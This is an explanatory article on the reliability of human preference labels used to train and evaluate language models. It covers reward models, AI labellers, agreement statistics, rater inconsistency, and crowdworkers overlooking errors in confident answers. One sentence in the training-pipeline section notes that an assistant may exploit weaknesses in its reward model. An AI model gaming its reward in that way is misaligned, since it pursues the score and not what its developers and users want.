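# Why human preference labels are not a gold standard

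## What is a preference label, and what would make it a gold standard?

A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt someone judged better. Companies that build assistants on large language models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train those assistants partly on such labels. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but it will continue a hateful or mistaken passage as readily as a sound one. Developers therefore train it further, first on example answers written by people and then on people's judgments of the model's own answers. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments come from raters, many of them crowdworkers who find the work through an online platform. Judgments have a practical advantage over written examples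 because most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

Researchers also use human labels to evaluate language models that do the rater's job. They compare the model's labels with human ones and count every difference as the model's mistake. This makes the human label a gold standard, a label that people treat as correct. Whether it deserves the name depends on how raters produce it and what it is supposed to be correct about.

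### From a rater's choice to a trained model

InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers hired about 40 contractors to compare the model's answers. A contractor saw a prompt, usually one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's test interface, and ranked four to nine responses to it. Each ranking was split into pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine. The record for each pair contains the prompt, the higher-ranked response and the lower-ranked one. The data covered 33,000 prompts. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

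Other developers show raters two responses and ask how much better one is than the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. But according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers still reduced the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The training signal included neither the strength of the preference nor the rater's reasons for it.

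A preference label doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, includes a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many different models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The label favours GPT-4's answer, but it would be the same whether the rater knew the right name, liked the note of caution or assumed the longer answer was better.

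The labels then go into a reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that puts out a single number, a score for the response. Training adjusts the scores until chosen responses tend to come out above rejected ones. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

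Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

For each label, training imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. If the reward model currently scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The gradient, which determines how strongly the label changes the score difference, is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. In this example, a label that contradicts the current scores therefore pushes on them almost three times as hard as one that confirms them, whether the rater was discerning or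 careless.

The formula also rests on three assumptions about people, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences never run in circles, a single number captures them, and it makes no difference which rater judged which pair. These assumptions often fail in practice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison. Raters also differ. A probability of 73% might mean that every rater leans towards A, or that 73% of raters always choose A and the rest never do. With one label per pair, nobody can tell which is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes the reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

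In the last step, the assistant writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. InstructGPT went through this step on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. Any habit of the raters that the reward model has picked up therefore carries over to responses that no rater saw. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the earlier version of the model, because the assistant may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu and colleagues explain. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the pairs directly without a separate reward model, but they depend just as heavily on the labels.

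### The same record from a language model

A language model can fill in the same record. Anthropic introduced the idea in 2022 as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) described a version in detail in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their AI labeller, a model from Google's PaLM 2 family, received instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a text with two candidate responses. The researchers recorded the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next thing to write. Because the order of the responses can sway a model, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They trained the reward model directly on these averages, such as 0.6 to 0.4, whereas a single human choice counts as 1 to 0. After that, the method is the same as RLHF.

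AI labels were attractive partly because they cost less. Lee and colleagues estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. In the course lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert gives a wider gap, with one human preference costing $1 to $10 or more and one from a model costing less than a cent. AI labels also arrive faster. In Lambert's example of a small contract with a data vendor, about $500,000 buys weekly deliveries over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. A team without that money or time can still run the experiment with an AI labeller.

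*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier edition of Lambert's book, already calls RLAIF a default method. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, but the mix of human and AI labels used for the latest models is not public.

### Three meanings of "gold standard"

People who call human labels a gold standard may mean any of three things. The first is that the labels define the target, so "better" means what people like. The second is that the labels are a good measure of something else, such as whether a response is true, useful or harmful. The third is that they are the right standard for testing AI labellers. These claims are easy to confuse because one label often serves all three purposes. In the South African case, the rater's choice was also the correct answer.

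In an invented example, a user with a cold asks whether some leftover antibiotics will help. Response A is warm and confident: yes, a short course should clear things up within days, and it is sensible to act early. Response B is curt: no, viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not act on viruses. The rater chooses A. The label correctly records what this rater liked, but it is wrong as a measurement of truth. If a researcher uses it as a yardstick, an AI labeller that chooses B loses a point even though B is correct. Training on the label also raises A's score relative to B's.

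An ordinary label records only what the rater chose. This rater probably did not really prefer A, and would probably have chosen B after a minute with a medical reference, but counting B as the preference changes the target from what people choose to what they would choose if they knew more. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing work that distinguishes revealed preferences from ideal preferences, interests and values. They say they settled on the user's inferred intention for simplicity.

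The target claim is most convincing where no right answer exists. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can look up which is better, so asking readers is a reasonable way to find out. Much of what people ask assistants to do is similar. Among the InstructGPT prompts, 46% asked the model to generate text and about 15% asked it to answer a question.

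Even for poems, someone has to decide whose liking counts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned their model to their contractors' preferences and to their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They do not claim that either group was the right source. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for, provide *evidence* about some fact, or have *authority* to settle the matter because they represent the public. Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, partly because the researchers screened applicants for agreement with themselves, with 75% as a soft cut-off on one test. Under extension, the designers' own labels are the gold standard, and a rater who departs from them has made an error. Authority would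 require a random or representative sample of the population, and about 40 contractors working to OpenAI's instructions are far from that.

A more basic doubt about the target claim is whether the label records a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF assumes each rater has a preference about the responses and that the task captures it. Decades of survey research have found that people sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when the responses plainly differ in quality. They worry about comparisons involving harm, political neutrality and other contested values, where developers arguably need the labels most.

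The measurement claim requires more of raters because, on Coyne's account, someone who gives evidence about a fact needs a basis for knowing it, such as expertise or first-hand experience. A rater needs no qualifications to prefer one poem to another, but their view on antibiotics is only as reliable as the knowledge or checking behind it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, since a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Labels also depend on the instructions raters receive. The InstructGPT researchers told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore label the same pair in opposite ways and follow the instructions both times.

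Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, and that AI data are the reverse. Bias is a consistent departure from some correct value. If people's choices define that value, human labels as a whole are unbiased by definition. But if the correct value is the truth about antibiotics, the rule is a factual claim about raters that could be false.

The yardstick claim depends on the other two, and studies that use it seldom say which one they are relying on. Lee and colleagues scored their AI labeller by how often its choice matched the human one, and called the result "accuracy". For summaries, they first removed every pair on which the human rater had not been confident, so the figure covers only the clearer cases. Researchers generally call an AI labeller an LLM judge when they use it for evaluation, and they usually merge several human ratings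 of each item into one gold label. *Tiny Moves* (2026), for instance, counts an error as present only if two human experts both flagged it. If one flag had been enough, the same two experts could have produced a different gold standard and a different result for the judge.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that a single correct label may not exist when an item is ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. In its experiments, the usual way of validating judges could select one that performed as much as 34% worse than the judge other methods selected. *JudgeBench* (2024) argues that earlier tests of LLM judges assumed crowdworkers judge objectively and make no mistakes, so it tests judges on whether a response is factually and logically correct.

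### Agreement, accuracy and self-consistency

Writers in this debate often confuse three quantities. *Agreement* is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. *Accuracy* is the share of labels that match an independently established right answer, and it exists only where there is such an answer. *Self-consistency* is how often one labeller gives the same label on seeing the same item again. Two labellers who both choose the antibiotics answer, and would do so again next week, have perfect agreement and self-consistency but zero accuracy. By these definitions, the "accuracy" that Lee and colleagues reported is agreement.

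Raw agreement flatters labellers, because two people who toss coins over a pair will match half the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. The most common version, Cohen's kappa, takes the observed agreement, subtracts what chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance. For two raters who agree on 70% of pairs and choose each side equally often:

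kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

So 70% agreement, which is close to what Ouyang and colleagues found among their contractors, is 40% of the way from coin-tossing to perfect agreement, or a kappa of 0.4. Kappa depends on how evenly the labels are split. If both raters choose the first response 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.56 in that case. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters.

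*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people and an LLM judge whether responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the people on 86.7% of items (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). The study concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but they don't measure how often the judge or the people were right.

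Any measurement must at least be self-consistent. *JudgeSense* (2026) applies this requirement to LLM judges, treating a judge as useless for measurement, however accurate it looks on average, if its verdict changes when someone rewords the request without changing its meaning. But a consistent labeller can still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may pass every repeat test while continuing to disagree with each other.

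How much this disagreement matters depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that checking whether raters agree makes sense when they are all trying to identify one thing, either a fact or what the designers want. When raters are meant to represent a population with differing views, there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a developer who drops the dissenters makes the labels less representative.

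## How often do human raters agree with one another and with themselves?

Raters in the early RLHF projects disagreed on roughly a quarter to more than a third of comparisons. When OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts in 2020, its researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and its hired raters agreed with the researchers on about 77%. In 2022, the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test and whose labels it didn't use for training, agreed about 77% of the time, so screening doesn't seem to have increased agreement. The same year, Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons in its data on helpful and harmless responses.

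Later figures vary much more. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), raters comparing two chains of reasoning agreed far more often. All three gave the same label to 70 of 100 pairs, although they had four labels to choose from. Agreement fell between these levels in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where raters compared replies in dementia-care conversations.

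*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed individual raters' labels for ordinary requests to an assistant in two large datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had graduate students relabel a sample of Anthropic's preference pairs.

| Source | Task | Raters | Items | Ties | Agreement |
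|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Choose the better of two assistant responses | Annotators, four per pair | 10,000 pairs | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5 | Annotators, three to five per pair | 12,000 pairs | Equal scores count as a tie | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Choose the better of two responses from Anthropic's data | Graduate students, two per pair | 720 pairs | Allowed | 59% if ties must match, 81% if a tie matches anything; weighted kappa 0.40 |
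| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Choose the more persuasive of two arguments | People who passed two attention checks | n = 288 | Apparently none | 56%; alpha 0.12 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Choose the better reply in a dementia-care conversation | Three per pair | 400 pairs | A third label | Fleiss' kappa 0.52; alpha 0.59 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Choose the better of two chains of reasoning | Three per pair | 100 pairs | Two labels: both good, both bad | Fleiss' kappa 0.71 |

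Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more raters. A weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so when one rater calls a response "slightly better" and another calls it "much better", the disagreement counts as smaller than if they had preferred different responses.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Counting ties differently can change the agreement rate by more than 20 percentage points. When Dsouza and Kovatchev required both students to give the same verdict, agreement was 59%. When they also counted cases where either student had no preference as agreement, it was 81%. The students chose the first response 43% of the time, chose the second 37% of the time, and had no preference 20% of the time. Guessing in those proportions would produce 36% agreement under the first rule and 68% under the second. After correcting for chance, the two results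 are nearly the same, at 0.36 and 0.40.

Chance correction can mislead too, since kappa can be very low when one label dominates. In an extreme case, two people checked 200 test items for *PairPref* (2026) and accepted 200 and 199 of them, which gave 99.5% agreement and a kappa of zero. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends chance-corrected statistics over raw percentages, but the *PairPref* case is a good reason to publish both, along with how often raters used each label.

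Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In the dementia-care comparisons, kappa was 0.52 overall but 0.78 when one model was plainly better than the other. Researchers can also raise agreement by removing difficult pairs after labeling. Dsouza and Kovatchev's kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64 when they dropped the pairs on which the students' verdicts were furthest apart, but an increase was almost inevitable because they selected those pairs for their disagreement. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored for their analysis.

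Agreement also depends on who is being compared. Anthropic's 63% is agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, two groups that may have understood the task differently, while InstructGPT's 73% is agreement among contractors with the same instructions. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's crowdworkers were less careful. Still, scoring conventions are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.12 for persuasiveness and 0.71 for chains of reasoning, because people agree more when they can check something in the responses.

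### Asking the same person twice

Most preference datasets cannot show whether raters agree with themselves, because the same rater seldom sees the same item again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small repeat test. Participants from the online platform Prolific compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. In each pair, only one response drew on stored details about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

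Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). When they had first called a response "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers concluded that slight preferences were too inconsistent, and built and tested their reward model only on strong ones.

With 75 comparisons, the margin of error runs from about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the comparisons coming from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is small enough that it could be due to chance. But the conditions favoured consistency, because the participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. A crowdworker reading a stranger's request probably has less information to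 judge by.

A simple calculation shows what 68% could mean. Suppose that a rater leans towards one response in every pair and chooses it with probability p each time, independently of any earlier choice. The probability of making the same choice twice is then:

p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who independently picks their favoured response four times in five will make the same choice twice on only 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with the same leanings and the same inconsistency would also agree on 68% of pairs. Much of the disagreement in the early RLHF papers could therefore have arisen even if everyone had the same tastes.

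Comparing raters' self-consistency with their agreement on the same pairs helps show where disagreement comes from. If one rater chooses a given response with probability p and another chooses it with probability q, their average self-consistency exceeds their agreement with each other by exactly (p − q)². A large gap would show that people differ in what they prefer, while a small one would suggest that most of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent.

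Dsouza and Kovatchev come close to comparing how often raters agree with themselves and with one another. Each student judged the same responses in two formats, once as pairs and once by scoring each response separately. A student's two verdicts matched 60% of the time, and the verdicts of two students comparing pairs matched 59% of the time. On more lenient measures, students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with one another. The rates were 88% and 81% when a tie counts as matching any verdict, and the kappas were 0.50 and 0.40. The change of format probably lowered self-agreement, so the true gap may be larger.

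The researchers conclude instead that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item, because few pairs that split the students in one format also split them in the other. But random mistakes would produce the same pattern, since they fall on different pairs each time. Repeating the task in the same format would have distinguished the two explanations.

Experts don't always agree with their own earlier scores either. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. When experts rescored a set of proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one. No score changed by more than one point, which suggests the experts weren't answering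 at random. The paper doesn't give the number of scores compared, which could be as low as eight based on these percentages.

### When there may be no preference to record

An inconsistent choice may still reflect a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish *non-attitudes*, which are answers from people with no view, from *constructed preferences*, which are judgments people form on the spot. A constructed preference contains some information, but it may change with the wording of the question or the moment it is asked. The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to political questions often had little relation to their answers to the same questions months earlier.

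Ghafouri and colleagues studied how consistently people rate similar prompts in two datasets: PRISM, where people scored model responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared each person's ratings of similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of a rater's usual shifts. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. The median rater's inconsistency rate was 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

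The PRISM figures are a poor measure of instability, because the researchers matched prompts but not responses. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers and may have had good reason to score them differently.

For a stricter test, the researchers kept only cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with differences of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They sorted these into four categories:

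| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the content offers no plausible basis for a preference | 25 (57%) | A stock reply to "Hello", which one person scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: there are several fair ways to judge the response | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, with scores of 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater seems to have misread or misunderstood something | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, with scores of 47 and 1 |
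| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, with scores of 63 and 85 |

The greeting is hard to explain as a change of taste. But the 44 cases do not show how common such swings are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and gave no count of identical items that raters scored alike. They also classified the cases by their own reading of the content, usually calling an inconsistency a non-attitude if they thought nobody could plausibly have a preference about that content. They put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category. The raters may have been inattentive or confused about the scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe what the raters were thinking.

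The paper's argument is mainly about contested values, yet all 25 non-attitudes involved generic exchanges or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases were about values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. The evidence for a complete absence of preference is therefore strongest in the generic and factual cases, which matter least for alignment.

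PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so the researchers tested whether wording changed its ratings. They found seven pairs of similar prompts, and a single researcher judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. Ratings within these three pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, the same researcher judged one prompt to be more harmful, but raters scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

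Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering for consistency would remove the more permissive raters. If this result holds, the errors from inconsistent raters don't cancel out when ratings are combined.

However, this part of the paper measures inconsistency by comparing the spread of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the spread of random sets of that person's ratings. Nobody rated anything twice. A rater who carefully separated mild prompts from severe ones within a theme would have a wide spread and could count as inconsistent, while one who gave every prompt in the theme a high score would look consistent. This may explain some of the link between consistency and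 stricter ratings.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to reconstruct. An appendix describes simulations that drew five raters per prompt and took the majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. More importantly, nobody has tested whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model, which the researchers call an open question. They found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer could not screen out inconsistent raters with a questionnaire about such traits.

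### Error, unclear instructions or different values

Two raters may choose different answers because one made a mistake, because they understood the task differently, or because they want different things from an answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, traces it to the data, the task and the annotators. The survey separately distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which is the only kind a model can learn from.

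Kraus and Kroll argue that the right explanation for disagreement between raters depends on the task. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one is wrong. If they are identifying sexist language, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and their disagreement is information worth keeping. Many tasks fall in between, with guidelines that settle most cases but leave some ambiguous. Preference labelling covers the whole range, sometimes within a single response, such as one with a factual error and an appealing tone.

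Zhang and colleagues make the strongest empirical case that disagreement reflects taste. They looked for pairs on which raters favoured different responses, leaving out those where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The pairs they kept made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. From 100 such pairs in each dataset, they drew up a list of ten causes, and three of the researchers then applied it to 50 new pairs from each, sometimes assigning several causes to one pair. Length was the most common cause, in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, followed by formatting in 20% and 32%. Ambiguous prompts were a cause in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%.

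The paper concludes from this that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotation mistakes. This goes further than the method allows, because the reasons for disagreement were inferred from reading the pairs, without asking the raters or having them judge the pairs again. Two responses may differ visibly in length even when raters choose between them almost at random. The "errors" in the list are errors in the model's responses, which raters may have noticed or weighed differently. The list has no category for a rater who was tired or skimming.

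Better evidence comes from pairs on which raters held strong preferences in opposite directions. These make up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for these disagreements, but some might disappear if the same people rated the pairs again, since strong preferences failed to repeat about a quarter of the time in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

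In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each response to a prompt as acceptable or not, rather than choose between responses. There were 107 prompts with three responses each, and three people judged each prompt. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more people. A method that picks a single winner would keep only one of these responses. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

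The experiment shows that people who choose one response may also find another acceptable, which a standard preference label cannot record. It is weaker evidence that participants judged from different cultural standpoints. They accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The argument for cultural differences therefore depends on the reasons participants wrote down, some of which describe coherent local or practical considerations.

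Researchers can't tell from an agreement rate alone why raters disagree. Showing raters the same item twice helps catch careless choices, because someone who chose carelessly will often choose differently the second time. It can't separate raters with different values from raters who read the instructions differently, since both may answer consistently. To tell these two groups apart, researchers need to ask raters how they understood the instructions, or change the instructions and see whether agreement rises. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may explain some of the disagreement among their students.

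People whose values differ should also disagree consistently across related questions. A 2024 survey of young Malaysians, which Chua and colleagues cite, found respondents almost evenly split nationally between supporting Bumiputera privileges, which favour Malays and indigenous groups, and supporting equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia supported equal treatment. Random error would not produce these differences between ethnic and regional groups. None of the preference datasets discussed here combines repeated items, varied instructions and enough judgments per person to divide its disagreement into the three parts.

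### What voting and averaging can repair

Majority voting works well when raters make mistakes independently. If each rater has an 80% chance of picking the better response, a majority of three picks it 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. A project that collects one label per pair, as InstructGPT mostly did, can't correct individual labels this way, although a reward model can still average out some errors across many similar pairs. Voting doesn't help when raters have no real preference. Five such raters still produce a majority, and the resulting label looks just like one that reflects a real preference.

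Voting also fails when raters err in the same direction. If each has only a 40% chance of picking the better response, a majority of three picks it 35% of the time, so adding raters makes the label worse. The reworded prompts in PluriHarms show both errors that averaging removes and errors that it preserves. Between two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the average moved by only about one point because the changes went both ways. Between the two reactor prompts, 24% changed their score that much, and the average fell by 15 points.

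When instructions are unclear, the majority label reflects the most common interpretation of them. If most raters take "helpful" to mean informative, that becomes the target even if the developer meant something else. Collecting more labels doesn't solve this. When Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the students' verdicts from both formats, the overall alpha stayed at 0.40, and the pairs that had divided the students most still had no clear answer.

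Clearer instructions can help, but an overly strict definition can lead raters to agree on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA used detailed rules to classify television programmes by how violent they were. The rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Experts may also be unable to write down the rules they use. Lin and colleagues tried to make a language model score proposals as each of their nine experts did, and adding the expert's stated criteria lowered the match for seven of them. However, the experts had written the criteria after scoring the proposals, and the method of adapting the model may also have contributed to the result.

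When people want different things, a majority vote records only what most of the raters wanted, so a pair that splits raters three to two gets the same label as one on which all five agree. Keeping every individual label preserves the proportions, but an ordinary reward model still gives each response only one score. It can represent a split by giving the two responses similar scores, but it also gives similar scores to two responses that everyone finds equally good.

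The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not reliably identify the pairs that divided raters. The researchers checked whether small score differences pointed to these pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that gave each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, and training on all the individual labels instead of the majority verdict didn't help. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did modestly better, reaching 0.58 to 0.65, and were about as good as the single-score models at predicting which response a rater would choose. But they could identify only where raters were likely to disagree. The training data contained no repeated judgments, so the models could not learn whether a wide range meant different tastes or careless reading.

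## Do raters prefer confident and long answers to accurate ones?

Raters share some mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct those. They overlook many factual errors, and they report fewer when the wording is confident. It is harder to tell whether they also prefer confidence or length for its own sake, because confident or long answers usually differ in content as well.

### Factual errors and assertive wording

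Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, set out to learn what a single quality score captures. They collected 900 outputs from four language models and from human writers. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing Amazon products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten kinds of error:

- harmful content
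- bad grammar or spelling
- posing as a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misreporting information from the request
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, much more than factual errors or misreported information did. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the study had little chance of detecting any effect.

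The low weight on factual errors could mean that people noticed them and didn't mind, or that they never noticed. The people who scored quality were not told to look for errors. Those who marked errors also agreed less about factual errors than about anything else they marked, with a chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Unreliable marks weaken the measured link between errors and quality scores in a regression, even if real errors matter a great deal to people.

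In one of the study's attention checks, the researchers paired a response with another that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked the mismatched response as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

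In a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 outputs, using hidden instructions to vary the models' style. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and two more asked for simple or complex language. A fifth set of outputs had no style instruction. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, replaced the human writers. Separate groups of crowdworkers again marked errors and scored quality, and a third group rated how assertive and how complex each output was. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

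The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

| Style instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found errors at about a fifth of the authors' rate in responses generated with no style instruction, more than half in cautious responses, and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for misreported information, which crowdworkers found in 2.6% of assertive responses and the authors found in 19.3%. The crowdworkers were asked a separate question about factual accuracy and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

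### How much the 2023 study establishes

The authors knew what they were testing, and they acknowledged that their own "expert" annotations (the quotation marks are theirs) were not strictly unbiased. Their percentages match only six errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the crowdworkers' drop from 7.1% to 2.2%, which covers about 300 responses per instruction before the removal of refusals. So crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive text, though nothing suggests that it contained fewer.

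Part of the shortfall may come from how the researchers combined the marks. In the first experiment, four crowdworkers checked each output and the majority decided, with a two-two split counting as half an error. If the second experiment used the same rule and each crowdworker independently caught 30% of the errors, the combined labels would show only about 22% of them, close to the result for responses with no style instruction. Individual crowdworkers may therefore have caught somewhat more errors than the table shows, though still far fewer than the authors did.

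The finding that people like assertive answers rests on a correlation. Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive. The second explanation is quite plausible because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and someone who thinks a response is good will probably also find it persuasive.

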